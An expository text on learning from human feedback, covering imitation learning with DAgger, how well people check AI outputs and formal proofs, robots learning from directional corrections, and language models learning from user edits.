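For 20 steps and an average error rate of 1%, the learner can botch as many as 20² × 0.01 = 4 extra steps on average. The number of steps is squared because it counts twice in the worst case. All of the error could fall on the first step, giving the learner a 20% chance of going wrong there, and that one mistake could spoil all 20 steps, which gives 0.2 × 20 = 4. Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems the number of botched steps does grow this fast, though in most tasks it grows more slowly.

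In their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the demonstrator first shows the task and the system learns to copy it. The system then attempts the task, and the demonstrator supplies the action she would have taken in each situation it reached. Developers add these answers to the earlier data, retrain the system on all of it and repeat. After a few rounds, the data include the wrong calendar and how to recover from it.

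The bound then becomes

learner's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + uTε

apart from a term that shrinks with more rounds of training. Here ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. When she can always recover quickly, u is about 1 and the extra cost is at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, a twentieth of the earlier figure. Doubling the task to 40 steps raises the bound for plain imitation to 16 and the bound for DAgger to only 0.4.

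The improvement depends on u being small. The manager can rebook a room in one step, but she can't unsend an invitation that has gone to the whole company. If a single action can ruin the rest of the task, u is close to T and the guarantee is no better than before. The error rate may also rise above 1%, because the situations the learner gets into can be messier than hers. Both bounds are relative to the demonstrator's cost, so DAgger doesn't compensate for her lack of skill.

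Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, and it did better than earlier methods in both. But it is demanding for the human, who has to say what to do in bad situations that she would never have got into herself. Verdicts on the system's own attempts cover the same situations and only require her to recognise that something has gone wrong. This is part of the appeal of having people approve an agent's actions. Editing an answer also starts from what the system did.

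### Where checking is easier, and where it isn't

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. Some other useful work is also easier to check than to do, including puzzles, many calculations and programs that come with thorough tests. The person checking needs to know how to run the test but doesn't need to know how the answer was found.

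Checking an answer saves less work when the only way to check it is to work it out again. To verify "Thursday 19 March", the manager has to look up the meeting, and once she has the right date she could have written it herself. Checking can save even less when the error is an omission. A summary that leaves out the most important clause of a contract may contain no false sentence, so she would have to read the contract to notice. In cases like these, a careful check takes nearly as much work as writing the answer, and a quick check takes less mainly because it misses things.

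A person can be quite good at finding faults and still give unreliable approvals, because one mistake is enough to reject an answer, but every part must be right to approve it. Lightman and colleagues expected easily checked final answers to become rarer as AI moved into more complex fields.

### How well people check AI readings

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether it was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions such as business travel.) No AI was actually involved. The researchers wrote the claims themselves, copying the kinds of error that language models had made on similar tables, and they had expert answers for comparison.

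The first three claims were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. Beck and colleagues measured performance on the other seven, of which four were wrong.

| Error in the claim | What it takes to catch it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled number, such as two digits confused | Compare the number with the table | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or scope | Find the right cell | About 77% |
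| Number that the task's rules exclude | Understand the rules | 31% |

Participants caught fewer than half of the errors in the last row, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin. Presumably many of them weren't guessing and found the wrong number convincing, even though the rules were on the screen the whole time. On another table the claim was correct, but seeing this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it.

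Checking an answer in this task was easy to the extent that a person could do it without understanding the table. A checker can catch a garbled digit by matching two numbers. But catching a breach of the rules requires the same knowledge as extracting the right value from scratch, so checking is then not much easier than writing the answer.

The researchers also varied what happened after a rejection. Half of the participants only had to click "Incorrect", while the others also had to enter the right value. Those who had to enter a value made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong claims (undercorrection) and rejected fewer right ones (overcorrection), and these two changes roughly cancelled out. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but there was no effect on accuracy in a regression that controlled for personal characteristics and time spent. Rejecting every claim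 would have scored 57%.

For someone trying to catch a dangerous error, fewer needless corrections wouldn't make up for more missed faults. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, but an overseer usually cares more about missed faults. Overcorrection may have fallen because a person who has to find the right value sometimes discovers that the claim already had it. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people check and correct claims, so that marking a claim wrong doesn't create more work for the checker.

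Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than the design of the task. About 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate overall, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics rejected more correct claims, but caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views.

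Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People whose first three claims were all wrong were no more careful afterwards. Participants spent about 55 seconds on a table whether the claim was right or wrong, which suggests that the errors they missed hadn't made them hesitate.

No group extracted the values without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether checking was easier or more accurate than writing the answers. The participants were crowdworkers, and specialists in emissions reporting would probably have caught more of the errors in the last row.

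### When the expert's answer is wrong

Specialists can be wrong too, and a capable AI system can now reveal their mistakes. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished research problems whose answers were simple to verify and hard to guess. They collected 50 problems, which would typically take a world expert about a day each, and converted the answers into numbers so that a program could grade them. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of under $3 a problem.

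The agent's score looked lower at first because several more of its answers didn't match the experts' solutions. When the researchers rechecked these cases with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' work. Once the experts corrected their solutions, the agent's answer was right in every case. A system trained on the original verdicts would have learned to avoid correct physics.

The disagreements were useful because they led the experts to recheck their own calculations. If the agent and an expert made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to look again. The program also graded only final numbers, so faulty reasoning could still have produced a right answer, as it could on the primary-school problems.

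These problems were also easy to verify, but only because an expert had already done the calculation, so checking an answer meant comparing two numbers. At the frontier of research, no expert answer exists to compare against. Chandra and colleagues think physicists are still needed to decide which questions are worth asking and to turn them into calculations, although they base this on their own experience and conversations.

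### What remains when a machine checks the proof

Mathematicians can check a proof without an answer key by confirming that each step follows from the earlier ones, but this is slow for long proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an internal model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. A wrong sign is easy to see for a reader who is looking at that line, but no reader could look at every line of 722 manuscripts in a day.

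A program can check a proof written in Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs in a form that a computer can verify step by step. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, and the three withdrawn ones did not. When Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to look for sign errors in it, but people still have to decide whether the theorem in the code is the one they care about.

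Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its built-in natural numbers, but those include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The resulting statement is false, though Lean accepts it as well-formed. People would soon notice this mistake, because no proof of the statement could pass. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is worse. If someone added the condition that c is smaller than a, Lean would pass a very short proof of a statement of no interest.

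*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, separates translating the statement from translating the proof. The hard part of translating a statement is making it mean what the mathematician meant. A reader of OpenAI's release could easily assume that the Lean code states a paper's main theorem when it doesn't, even if the code has no errors. Xena counts around 38 such cases among 290 theorems with Lean code, though OpenAI never said that the code stated the main theorem in those cases. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

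A specialist can usually compare a formal statement with the original quickly if the formal terms come from Lean's standard library, which human experts have checked. Newer subjects need definitions that the library lacks. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the library. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal theorem means. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

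Checking an answer can itself take a lot of work. Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long. Xena's author couldn't check it without running out of memory until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean's own checker has also had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through.

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large effort to formalize mathematics but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Faulty definitions are an obvious way this could happen, because every later theorem that uses one inherits the fault, and the proof checker Lean will still accept the proofs. Checking a definition takes someone who knows the subject well enough to have written it.

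## How can a system learn from a direction alone?

When the manager types "less formal", she tells the assistant which direction to move in but not how far. A robot gets the same kind of feedback when someone presses a key for "left" or pushes its arm a little lower. Roboticists have worked out what a system can infer from such a direction and which assumptions that inference requires.

Research on this question usually starts with a robot that plans its motion by minimising a cost. Cost is the negative of utility, so lower is better. It is a weighted sum of features of the motion, such as how close the arm comes to a laptop and how high it carries a mug above the table. Each weight sets how much its feature counts. The robot has the list of features but not the weights that a particular person would choose. She probably couldn't state them either, but she can watch the motion and object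 to it.

### Learning from the size of a push

Traditionally, a robot arm treats a push as a disturbance and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that this wastes information, because people often push a robot when it is doing something wrong. Their robot estimates the path that the person wanted by spreading the effect of her push along the planned path. It then adjusts each weight by the difference between the two paths:

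new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the wanted path − feature on the planned path)

Here α sets the size of the step, and the formula is for a reward, where higher is better. If the wanted path stays farther from the person, the weight on distance from people goes up. In a user study, Bajcsy and colleagues found that people spent less effort and time pushing a robot that learned this way than one that went back to its old path.

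A harder push bends the path more and tends to change the weights more, so this robot learns from magnitude corrections. It relies on the bent path being better than the planned one, a common assumption in work on physical corrections according to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025).

### From a nudge to an inequality

Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, threw away the size of the push and kept only its direction. Their robot plans the best motion by its guessed weights and starts to carry it out. The person watches and, when she sees something wrong, presses a key that stands for a force in some direction. The method assumes that

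(direction in which the true cost falls fastest) · (nudge) > 0

The dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. The assumption that this product is positive is called the half-space condition. A nudge of any length meets it by pointing anywhere in the better half of all possible directions.

Suppose a nudge moves the arm away from the laptop. The robot can use its features and its own mechanics to calculate how the nudge changes each part of the cost. Suppose each unit of nudge lowers closeness to the laptop by 1 and raises the penalty for stopping short of the target, a fixed part of the cost, by 2. If w is the weight on closeness, the total cost changes by 2 − w per unit of nudge. By the half-space condition, this change must be negative under the person's true weights, so her w is greater than 2.

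A nudge that affects several features gives an inequality of the same form with more terms:

s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + b < 0

Here s₁ and s₂ are the nudge's effects on the first and second features, and b is its effect on the fixed part. Only the weights are unknown.

In the laptop example, the robot's guess for w must have been exactly 2, because its plan was already the best one by its own weights and a tiny nudge would not change the cost it had calculated. The boundary of every inequality therefore runs through the current guess, and the correction rules out that guess along with everything on the wrong side.

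### Cutting away the wrong weights

In a toy case, a robot has to learn two weights, each between 0 and 4, whose true values are 3 and 1. The possible pairs fill a square with an area of 16, and the robot starts in the middle.

| Guess | Correction | Weights still possible | Area left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | "More of the first" | First 2 to 4, second 0 to 4 | 8 |
| (3, 2) | "Less of the second" | First 2 to 4, second 0 to 2 | 4 |
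| (3, 1) | None needed | | |

The person said only "more" or "less", so the robot set the size of each change by moving to the middle of the remaining range. It reached the exact value only because the numbers in this example are convenient.

The toy case also has the person correct the weights directly. In the real method, she corrects the robot's motion, and the robot infers the weights from the inequality. A nudge usually affects several features at once, so the cuts run at an angle and the region becomes an irregular polygon, or its equivalent in more dimensions. If the guess is near an edge of that region, a cut may remove only a sliver. Jin and colleagues therefore use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region as the next guess. For a rectangle, this is the rectangle's centre.

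With r weights, they state that at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the region survives each correction, which is 80% for five weights. (For two weights the stated fraction is slightly too good. If the region is a triangle, a cut through the centre can leave 5/9 of it instead of 1/2, though repeated cuts still shrink it exponentially.) From this they derive the largest number of corrections the method could need:

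K = r log(R/ε) / −log(1 − 1/r)

R is the largest size a weight can have, and ε is the desired accuracy. For a simulated pendulum with four weights of up to 5 and an accuracy of 0.1, K is 55. With 20 weights and the same settings, K would be about 1,500, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows.

The guarantee covers only the size of the region, and a small region can still be long and thin. If the true first weight in the toy case were 3.1, the person could keep correcting only that weight, and each correction would halve the area while the guess for the second weight stayed at 2. But a robot can often move correctly before it has the right weights. In the pendulum simulation, the motion was right after about 10 corrections, and the weights were right after about 20.

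### Why the right size is hard to give

Suppose a robot carries a mug 10 centimetres too high, and being too low is as bad as being too high by the same distance. Lowering the mug by anything less than 20 centimetres is an improvement. When the mug is only 1 centimetre too high, "lower" is still the right direction, but the robot must lower it by less than 2 centimetres to improve.

The same is true in more dimensions. A valid magnitude correction must produce a motion with a lower true cost than the current one. The set of such motions shrinks to nothing as the current motion approaches the goal, while valid directions always fill half the space.

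Accepting half the space is less lenient than it sounds, however, since a coin toss between "higher" and "lower" would also be right half the time. A person doesn't have to judge how far off the mug is, but she still has to judge which way, and that may be hard when the mug is only 1 centimetre too high or too low.

Jin and colleagues call a push that goes too far an over-correction. In the experiment on emissions tables, overcorrection meant a different mistake, rejecting a correct claim. Jin and colleagues demonstrated their problem on the pendulum with simulated corrections of three fixed sizes. At the largest size, the magnitude method learned fastest, but after about 30 corrections the motion suddenly got much worse. At a size about a third smaller, it stayed stable but learned slowly. The directional method found the true weights every time.

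This was a hard test for the magnitude method, because a real person would probably push more gently as the robot got closer. Experiments with people could show whether they can do that well enough.

### What happened when people tried both

Jin and colleagues recruited 17 volunteers from Purdue University's College of Engineering, 16 of them men, to play two simulation games. In one, they taught a robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, they taught a quadrotor drone to fly through a gate. The robots had no information about the obstacle or the gate. Participants corrected the robots with the same keys under both methods, but in the magnitude version a longer press counted as a larger correction. Everyone played five rounds of each game with each method, in varying order, and didn't know which method was in use.

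| | Directional | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Success, robot arm | 97.65% | 80% |
| Success, quadrotor | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per success, robot arm | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Corrections per success, quadrotor | 3.27 | 12.20 |

All four differences were statistically significant. With the magnitude method, participants also lost an average of 0.82 rounds of the arm game before they began to succeed consistently, compared with none for the directional method. Ten of the 17 said the robot seemed much "smarter" with the directional method.

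In one recorded round of the arm game, the weight on the angle of the second joint could lie between −3 and 3, so the robot began with a guess of 0. The participant pressed "left", and the guess moved to −1.5, halfway to the limit. After one more "left" and one "down", the arm got past the obstacle.

The study doesn't show how much of the advantage came from asking people for less, because the two methods also learned differently. One jumped to the middle of a region, while the other took small steps from its last guess. In the pendulum simulation, the directional method needed fewer corrections even at correction sizes that caused no over-correction, so part of its lead probably comes from the learning rule. Jin and colleagues also measured effort by the number of corrections, which is weak evidence of how hard participants had to think before each one.

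They then tried the method on a real drone. In a single training run, one person who was new to the research but had practised on the game taught it to fly through a gate with three corrections. On the third flight, the drone made an emergency stop to avoid hitting the gate, but the correction the person had already given still counted. On the fourth, it got through.

### Learning where the limits are

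Sometimes a robot already has the right goal but doesn't know what it must avoid. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the cutting method to safety limits. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot keeps replanning a short way ahead. Developers give the robot the objective for its task, and it learns from nudges which motions a person considers unsafe.

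The method adds a penalty to the cost that grows without bound as the motion approaches the limit:

total = task cost − γ log(margin)

The margin is the distance from the limit, measured on the limit's own scale, and γ sets how cautious the robot is. Because of the logarithm, a nudge's effect on safety counts ten times as much at a margin of 0.1 as at a margin of 1. This fits the idea that people pay more attention to safety, and less to the task, as danger gets closer.

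Each nudge now gives two inequalities. The first comes from applying the half-space condition to this total. The second comes from the assumption that the robot is still within the person's limits when she corrects it, since correcting a vehicle after a crash is useless. If she reacts too late, the second inequality is false and removes the true limits from the search.

Xie and colleagues also prove that the corrections must end. They assume that a person would accept a range of settings and that every correction is right for all settings in that range. Suppose that in the toy case she would accept any pair of weights within 0.1 of the truth. Those pairs fill a disc of area about 0.0314. If every correction halves the remaining area of the square, nine corrections would leave an area of 0.03125, too small to hold the disc. She can therefore give at most eight corrections before the robot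 reaches a setting she accepts.

Fifteen people at Arizona State University tested the method on two simulated robots and a real one. In the drone game, a trial succeeded only if the drone flew through a gate to varying targets six times in a row. In the real experiment, people pushed a robot arm by hand to teach it to pour water into a sink while moving past it. They trained it with the spout sealed. A trial succeeded if the arm then poured more than 50 grams of water into the sink.

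| Task | Success | Corrections per success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone, gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm, narrow slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm, pouring water | 84.0% | 6.88 |

The drone's limit had 20 weights, so people succeeded with far fewer corrections than a worst-case calculation would suggest. These studies didn't test another method for comparison, so they show that people can teach limits this way but not that it is the best way. In a pendulum simulation, a method that used both size and direction needed 240 corrections on average, compared with about 12 for the cutting method. But the simulated corrections were all the same size, so their size gave the first method no useful information.

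The robots learned about the limits only where people corrected them. In the drone game, all the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept approaching the gate's top edge and most corrections came there. The learned limit matched the top edge but not the bottom one. Xie and colleagues expect that the drone would fail if someone gave it a target below the gate, even though it had passed every test the participants set. The researchers suggest training on more varied targets.

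### When the goal isn't on the robot's list

A robot can learn only a goal it can express with its features and the range of weights it considers. In the toy case, suppose the true first weight is 5 but the robot considers nothing above 4. The person keeps asking for more, and the guess goes from 2 to 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, without ever reaching 5.

Xie and colleagues use this pattern as a warning. They prove that if the true weights lie outside the starting range, the search closes in on the edge of that range. When the corrections run out and the guess is close to the edge, the system reports that its assumptions are probably wrong. In one simulation, they set the upper limit at 0.8 although one of the true weights was 1, and the system stopped after seven corrections. A developer could then widen the range and start again.

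The proof covers weights that are out of range, but not a missing feature. Suppose the person pushes the arm away from a puddle on the table, and the robot has no feature for puddles. If the laptop happens to be on the same side as the puddle, the robot may conclude that she wants it to keep farther from the laptop. Later nudges might contradict this conclusion and leave no possible weights, which would reveal the problem, or they might happen to be consistent with it and leave the problem hidden.

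*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) addresses this more general case. It points out that a robot that only keeps track of uncertainty still works out which of its hypotheses is most likely without considering that all of them might be wrong. In the paper's method, the robot estimates how well any of its hypotheses explains a correction and uses that estimate to decide how to learn from it. In the puddle case, the robot would ideally change its weights very little.

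Developers can also choose features that assume less. Jin and colleagues recommend general polynomials when nobody knows which features matter, and in the arm game they used the joint angles and their squares. This let the arm get past an obstacle even though its cost function had no term for one. But the arm learned a motion that happened to miss the obstacle, so it might need to be taught again if someone moved it.

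*From Action Labels to Sets* also avoids the need for a cost function. Each correction defines a set of acceptable actions, and the policy learns to choose from that set. The problem is harder when corrections are given in words, because nobody has a complete list of the features of a good email.

### When the cost isn't smooth

The half-space condition refers to the direction in which the true cost falls fastest, so it requires a cost that changes gradually. If the person cares only whether the water spills, a small change to a motion that spills everything may still spill everything. The condition cannot hold there, because no small change lowers the cost. Developers would need to substitute a measure that changes more gradually, such as the tilt of the pot.

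A smooth cost can also have several low points, for example when a robot could pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. Jin and colleagues say their method still works if every correction aims at the same low point. If the person steers left on one attempt and right on the next, each correction may be sensible, but together they can rule out the true weights. Two people teaching the same robot could easily do this without noticing. The robot may also settle at a nearby low point when a better one exists farther away.

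### When the person nudges the wrong way

People sometimes press the wrong key, so both methods average several nudges before making a cut. A single nudge can then be wrong as long as the average is right. Averaging doesn't help when someone has misunderstood which way a key turns the drone, and in the first study a typical success took only three or four corrections, which leaves little to average.

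In the toy case, suppose the person says "less of the first" at the start by mistake. The robot discards every value above 2, including the true value of 3. Her later requests for more can only move the guess back towards 2. A check at the edge of the original range would miss this, because the cut at 2 is in the middle of that range.

Xie and colleagues report that wrong cuts were the main reason for failure in their user studies. In one failed drone trial, the participant gave a mistaken "up" at the beginning and never managed to correct it.

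*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by a partly different team, changes the cuts to tolerate some wrong answers. It uses preference judgements, each of which also rules out some of the possible goals. The system collects ten answers at a time and, if it allows for 20% errors, keeps every goal that agrees with at least eight of them. The true goal is not ruled out as long as no batch has more than two wrong answers.

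With 30% of the answers wrong, a simulated walking robot scored 417 with this method and 277 with a standard one, while a robot with the true reward scored 473. The people giving the answers were also simulated, and the researchers set the allowance to the actual error rate, which a developer wouldn't normally know. Setting the allowance too high seems safer than setting it too low. When 20% of the answers were wrong, allowing for 30% made little difference, while allowing for none made the results much worse. But a larger allowance removes less with each batch, so the researchers expect it to require more answers.

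The same voting could work for directions, since each direction also gives an inequality. But the weights that satisfy eight of ten inequalities may form several separate regions, so the robot could no longer find its next guess by fitting a single ellipsoid.

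## What does a system learn when a person edits its answer?

When a manager responds to an assistant's draft email by typing "less formal", the assistant has to guess how far to go. When she edits the draft herself, it gets a text that she was willing to send. The assistant can learn to copy that text, but the text may not be ideal, because people tend to stop editing once a text is good enough. The assistant can also learn from her edit by assuming only that the edited version is better than the draft.

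### Learning from slight improvements

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) proposed a method called coactive learning. In each round, the system presents the answer that scores highest under its current weights, and the user returns one she likes better. She doesn't have to find the best answer or give a score. As with the robots, an answer's utility is a weighted sum of its features, and the system has to learn the weights. It updates them much as the robot arm that learned from pushes did, by adding the features of the returned answer and subtracting those of the presented one.

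Suppose the assistant tracks two features of an email: whether its greeting is friendly and how many stock phrases it contains. Both weights start at 0. The assistant's draft to Tom had a stiff greeting and one stock phrase, "I am writing to inform you that". The manager's version had a friendly greeting and no stock phrases. The weight on friendly greetings therefore rises to 1, the weight on stock phrases falls to −1, and the next draft opens with "Hi Tom". The manager also corrected the date, but neither feature depends on the date, so the assistant learns nothing from that correction.

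Users can give this kind of feedback without meaning to. Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students who had answered questions with Google's search engine. For each search, they moved the results that a student had clicked to the top of the list. Judged by people's rankings of the same results, the new list was better than the one the student had seen for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. (About two-thirds of the students had seen Google's results in a deliberately altered order.)

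### What small improvements cost

The amount a system can learn depends on how much each edit helps. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback α-informative if it closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the presented answer and the best one:

U(returned) − U(presented) ≥ α × [U(best) − U(presented)]

U is the user's utility, and α lies between 0 and 1. This α is unrelated to the one that set the step size for the robot arm. If the draft has a utility of 2 and the best possible email has 12, an edit must reach at least 3 when α = 0.1 and 12 when α = 1. The system doesn't need the value of α.

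Regret is the amount by which the system's answer falls short of the best one. If every edit is α-informative, then over T rounds

average regret ≤ 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T)

Here R is the maximum length of a feature vector, and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the user's true weight vector. An extra term accounts for edits that improve the answer less than assumed or make it worse.

The proof uses two facts. First, the system presented its answer because no other scored higher under its current weights, so the change that an edit suggests never has a positive inner product with those weights. This limits how fast the weights grow, and after T rounds their length is at most 2R√T. Second, each edit raises the inner product of the system's weights and the true weights by exactly the utility that the edit gained. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so all the edits together gain at most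 2R√T‖w\*‖. Each edit recovered at least a fraction α of the missing utility, so the total missing utility is at most 2R√T‖w\*‖/α. Dividing by T gives the bound on the average.

The guarantee gets much weaker when edits are small. If R and ‖w\*‖ are both 1, the bound falls to 0.1 after 400 rounds with α = 1 and after 40,000 rounds with α = 0.1. Edits a tenth as good need a hundred times as many rounds because T appears under a square root. A manager who sends 100 such emails a week would reach that bound in four weeks with perfect edits and in nearly eight years with the small ones.

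This is a worst case, and learning can be much faster. Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated users on a dataset of web searches, with α set to 1 and to 0.1. Regret differed by much less than a factor of ten, because many of the edits improved the answer by more than the minimum. In a test on film recommendations, the simulated user always returned the smallest improvement allowed, and learning was much faster at higher values of α.

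Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that for any learning method there are problems where average regret shrinks no faster than 1/√T, even if the user returns the best answer every time. In their example, each request depends on a feature that has never mattered before, so earlier edits don't help. This lower bound matches the upper bound in T, but it doesn't show that small edits must take a hundred times as many rounds.

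### Why not treat the edit as ideal?

A system can learn the wrong thing if it treats a slightly improved answer as the best one. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, tested this with robots that carried objects such as knives, eggs and bowls of water. One method treated each motion a person had improved as better than the robot's own, and another treated it as the ideal. Experts had rated the possible motions from 1 to 5. In grocery tasks, the first method's top-ranked motion earned on average 89% of the best available rating, and the second method's earned 45%. In household tasks the figures were 85% and 54%. The methods also updated their weights differently, so the assumption about the feedback may not explain the whole gap.

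*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extended the regret bound to language models. Its method treats the edited text as preferred to the draft and trains on the pair with DPO. A stronger model simulated the user, and the trained model improved even in a version where the simulated user rewrote only the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of a summary.

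In another version, the simulated user returned a whole new answer that was barely better than the draft. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on choices between two of its own answers. The simulated user could supply text that the model would not have written, but a real manager would have to write that text herself.

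Edits may also get worse as the system gets better. When Tucker and colleagues let the simulated user return its best attempt even if it was worse than the draft, the share of harmful edits rose during training to over 35% for summaries and over 45% for an assistant's answers, though the models still improved.

### People who make only small changes

Some answers are too complicated for anyone to find the best version. A dispatcher editing a computer-generated delivery route might swap two stops and then two more, without looking for the shortest route overall. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extends the theory to such cases. In the paper, the expert keeps making small changes as long as each one adds at least κ to the utility, then stops. The system also only has to find a plan that it estimates no single small change would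 improve.

They measure the expert's effort by the number of changes. With the same update as before, the average effort per problem is at most 2R‖w\*‖/(κ√T). They get a stronger result by multiplying each update by the number of changes the expert made, so that the system learns most from the plans that needed the most work. The total effort over all problems is then at most

4R²‖w\*‖²/κ²

If R and ‖w\*‖ are 1 and κ is 0.1, the expert makes at most 400 changes, no matter how many problems arrive. In simulations, this version did best at planning a single salesperson's route but worst in a test with four salespeople and no noise.

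The theorem requires the expert's utility to be a weighted sum of features that the system can observe. It also bounds only the expert's effort. When she stops making changes, no small change is worth her trouble, but a completely different route might still be much better.

### Three ways to read one edit

The assistant's 20-word draft to Tom read, "Dear Mr Hale, I am writing to inform you that the project meeting will take place on Thursday 19 March." Suppose the manager is in a hurry this time and changes only "Dear Mr Hale" to "Hi Tom". She has replaced two words and deleted one, but left the wrong date in place.

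Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a system can learn from such an edit in three ways. It can imitate the new text, treat the new text as preferred to the old, or treat the amount of editing as a penalty on the old text. They measure the amount of editing by the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the old text into the new. Here that number is 3, or 0.15 per word of the draft.

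| Reading | What training uses | The three changed words | The 17 untouched words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The new text | "Hi Tom" becomes more likely | They become more likely too, including "19 March" |
| Preference | Both texts | "Hi Tom" gains on "Dear Mr Hale" | They mostly cancel out, because both texts contain them |
| Cost | The old text and the number 3 | They make the draft costly, but the system isn't told which words they were | They add nothing to the cost |

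If the system treats the amount of editing as a penalty, it trains a model to predict how much editing a draft will need, then uses reinforcement learning to write drafts that are predicted to need little. The system isn't given "Hi Tom" as the replacement, so it has to learn from many drafts that stiff greetings to Tom lead to more editing. The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how serious a fault is. Changing "19" to "12" would have counted as a third as much editing as changing the greeting, though it determines whether Tom turns up on the right day.

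### What the theory assumes about users

To compare the three readings, Misra and colleagues need an assumption about how people edit. They call it the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

Here x is the request, y and y′ are two texts, and q(y′ | x, y) is the chance that the user turns y into y′. The best policy, π\*, keeps the expected amount of editing low without moving far from the starting model. If the best policy is nine times as likely to write the "Hi Tom" version as the "Dear Mr Hale" version, then the manager is nine times as likely to change the stiff version into the friendly one as to do the reverse (for example, 45% of the time versus 5%).

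The equation allows for some bad edits, provided that good ones are more common in the right proportion. It plays the same role for edits as the Bradley–Terry formula does for choices. Misra and colleagues show that if the equation holds, the pairs of old and new texts follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which justifies training on them with DPO.

They also assume that the user has at least some chance γ of turning any given draft into the best answer in a single edit. This excludes a manager who always stops editing after the greeting, because she would have no chance of doing so when the draft had other faults.

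The "best" policy here is only the one whose answers the user is expected to edit least. If the manager never looks at dates, a wrong date doesn't increase the expected editing, so the best policy may still get dates wrong.

### When each reading works

Imitating edited answers works well if people correct them fully. Misra and colleagues prove that one round of editing leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the distance between the system's policy and the best one. At most 20% of the distance remains when γ = 0.8, but as much as 90% could remain when γ = 0.1. Collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't reduce this remaining distance, because the system learns to write answers like the edited ones, including whatever people left uncorrected.

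Treating an edit as a preference works well when people stop editing early, because it only requires the new text to be better than the old one, not close to the best. But if the edits involve only a narrow range of texts, training may lead the policy to write things that nobody has compared.

A system can learn from how much a person edits its drafts without using the balance equation. This should work best when a simple rule predicts the amount of editing and the starting model already writes good drafts fairly often. If good drafts are rare, the system has little evidence of what a draft that needs little editing looks like.

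Misra and colleagues tested the first two readings on writing emails and summaries. They left out the cost reading because their version of it was impractical to compute. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the drafts, and a larger one, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user. The user had a hidden list of preferences for each kind of source document, such as bullet points for one and questions and answers for another. A "strong" user edited the text to meet the whole list, while a "weak" user picked only some of the preferences to meet each time. The training data contained 10,000 emails and 20,000 summaries for each type of user.

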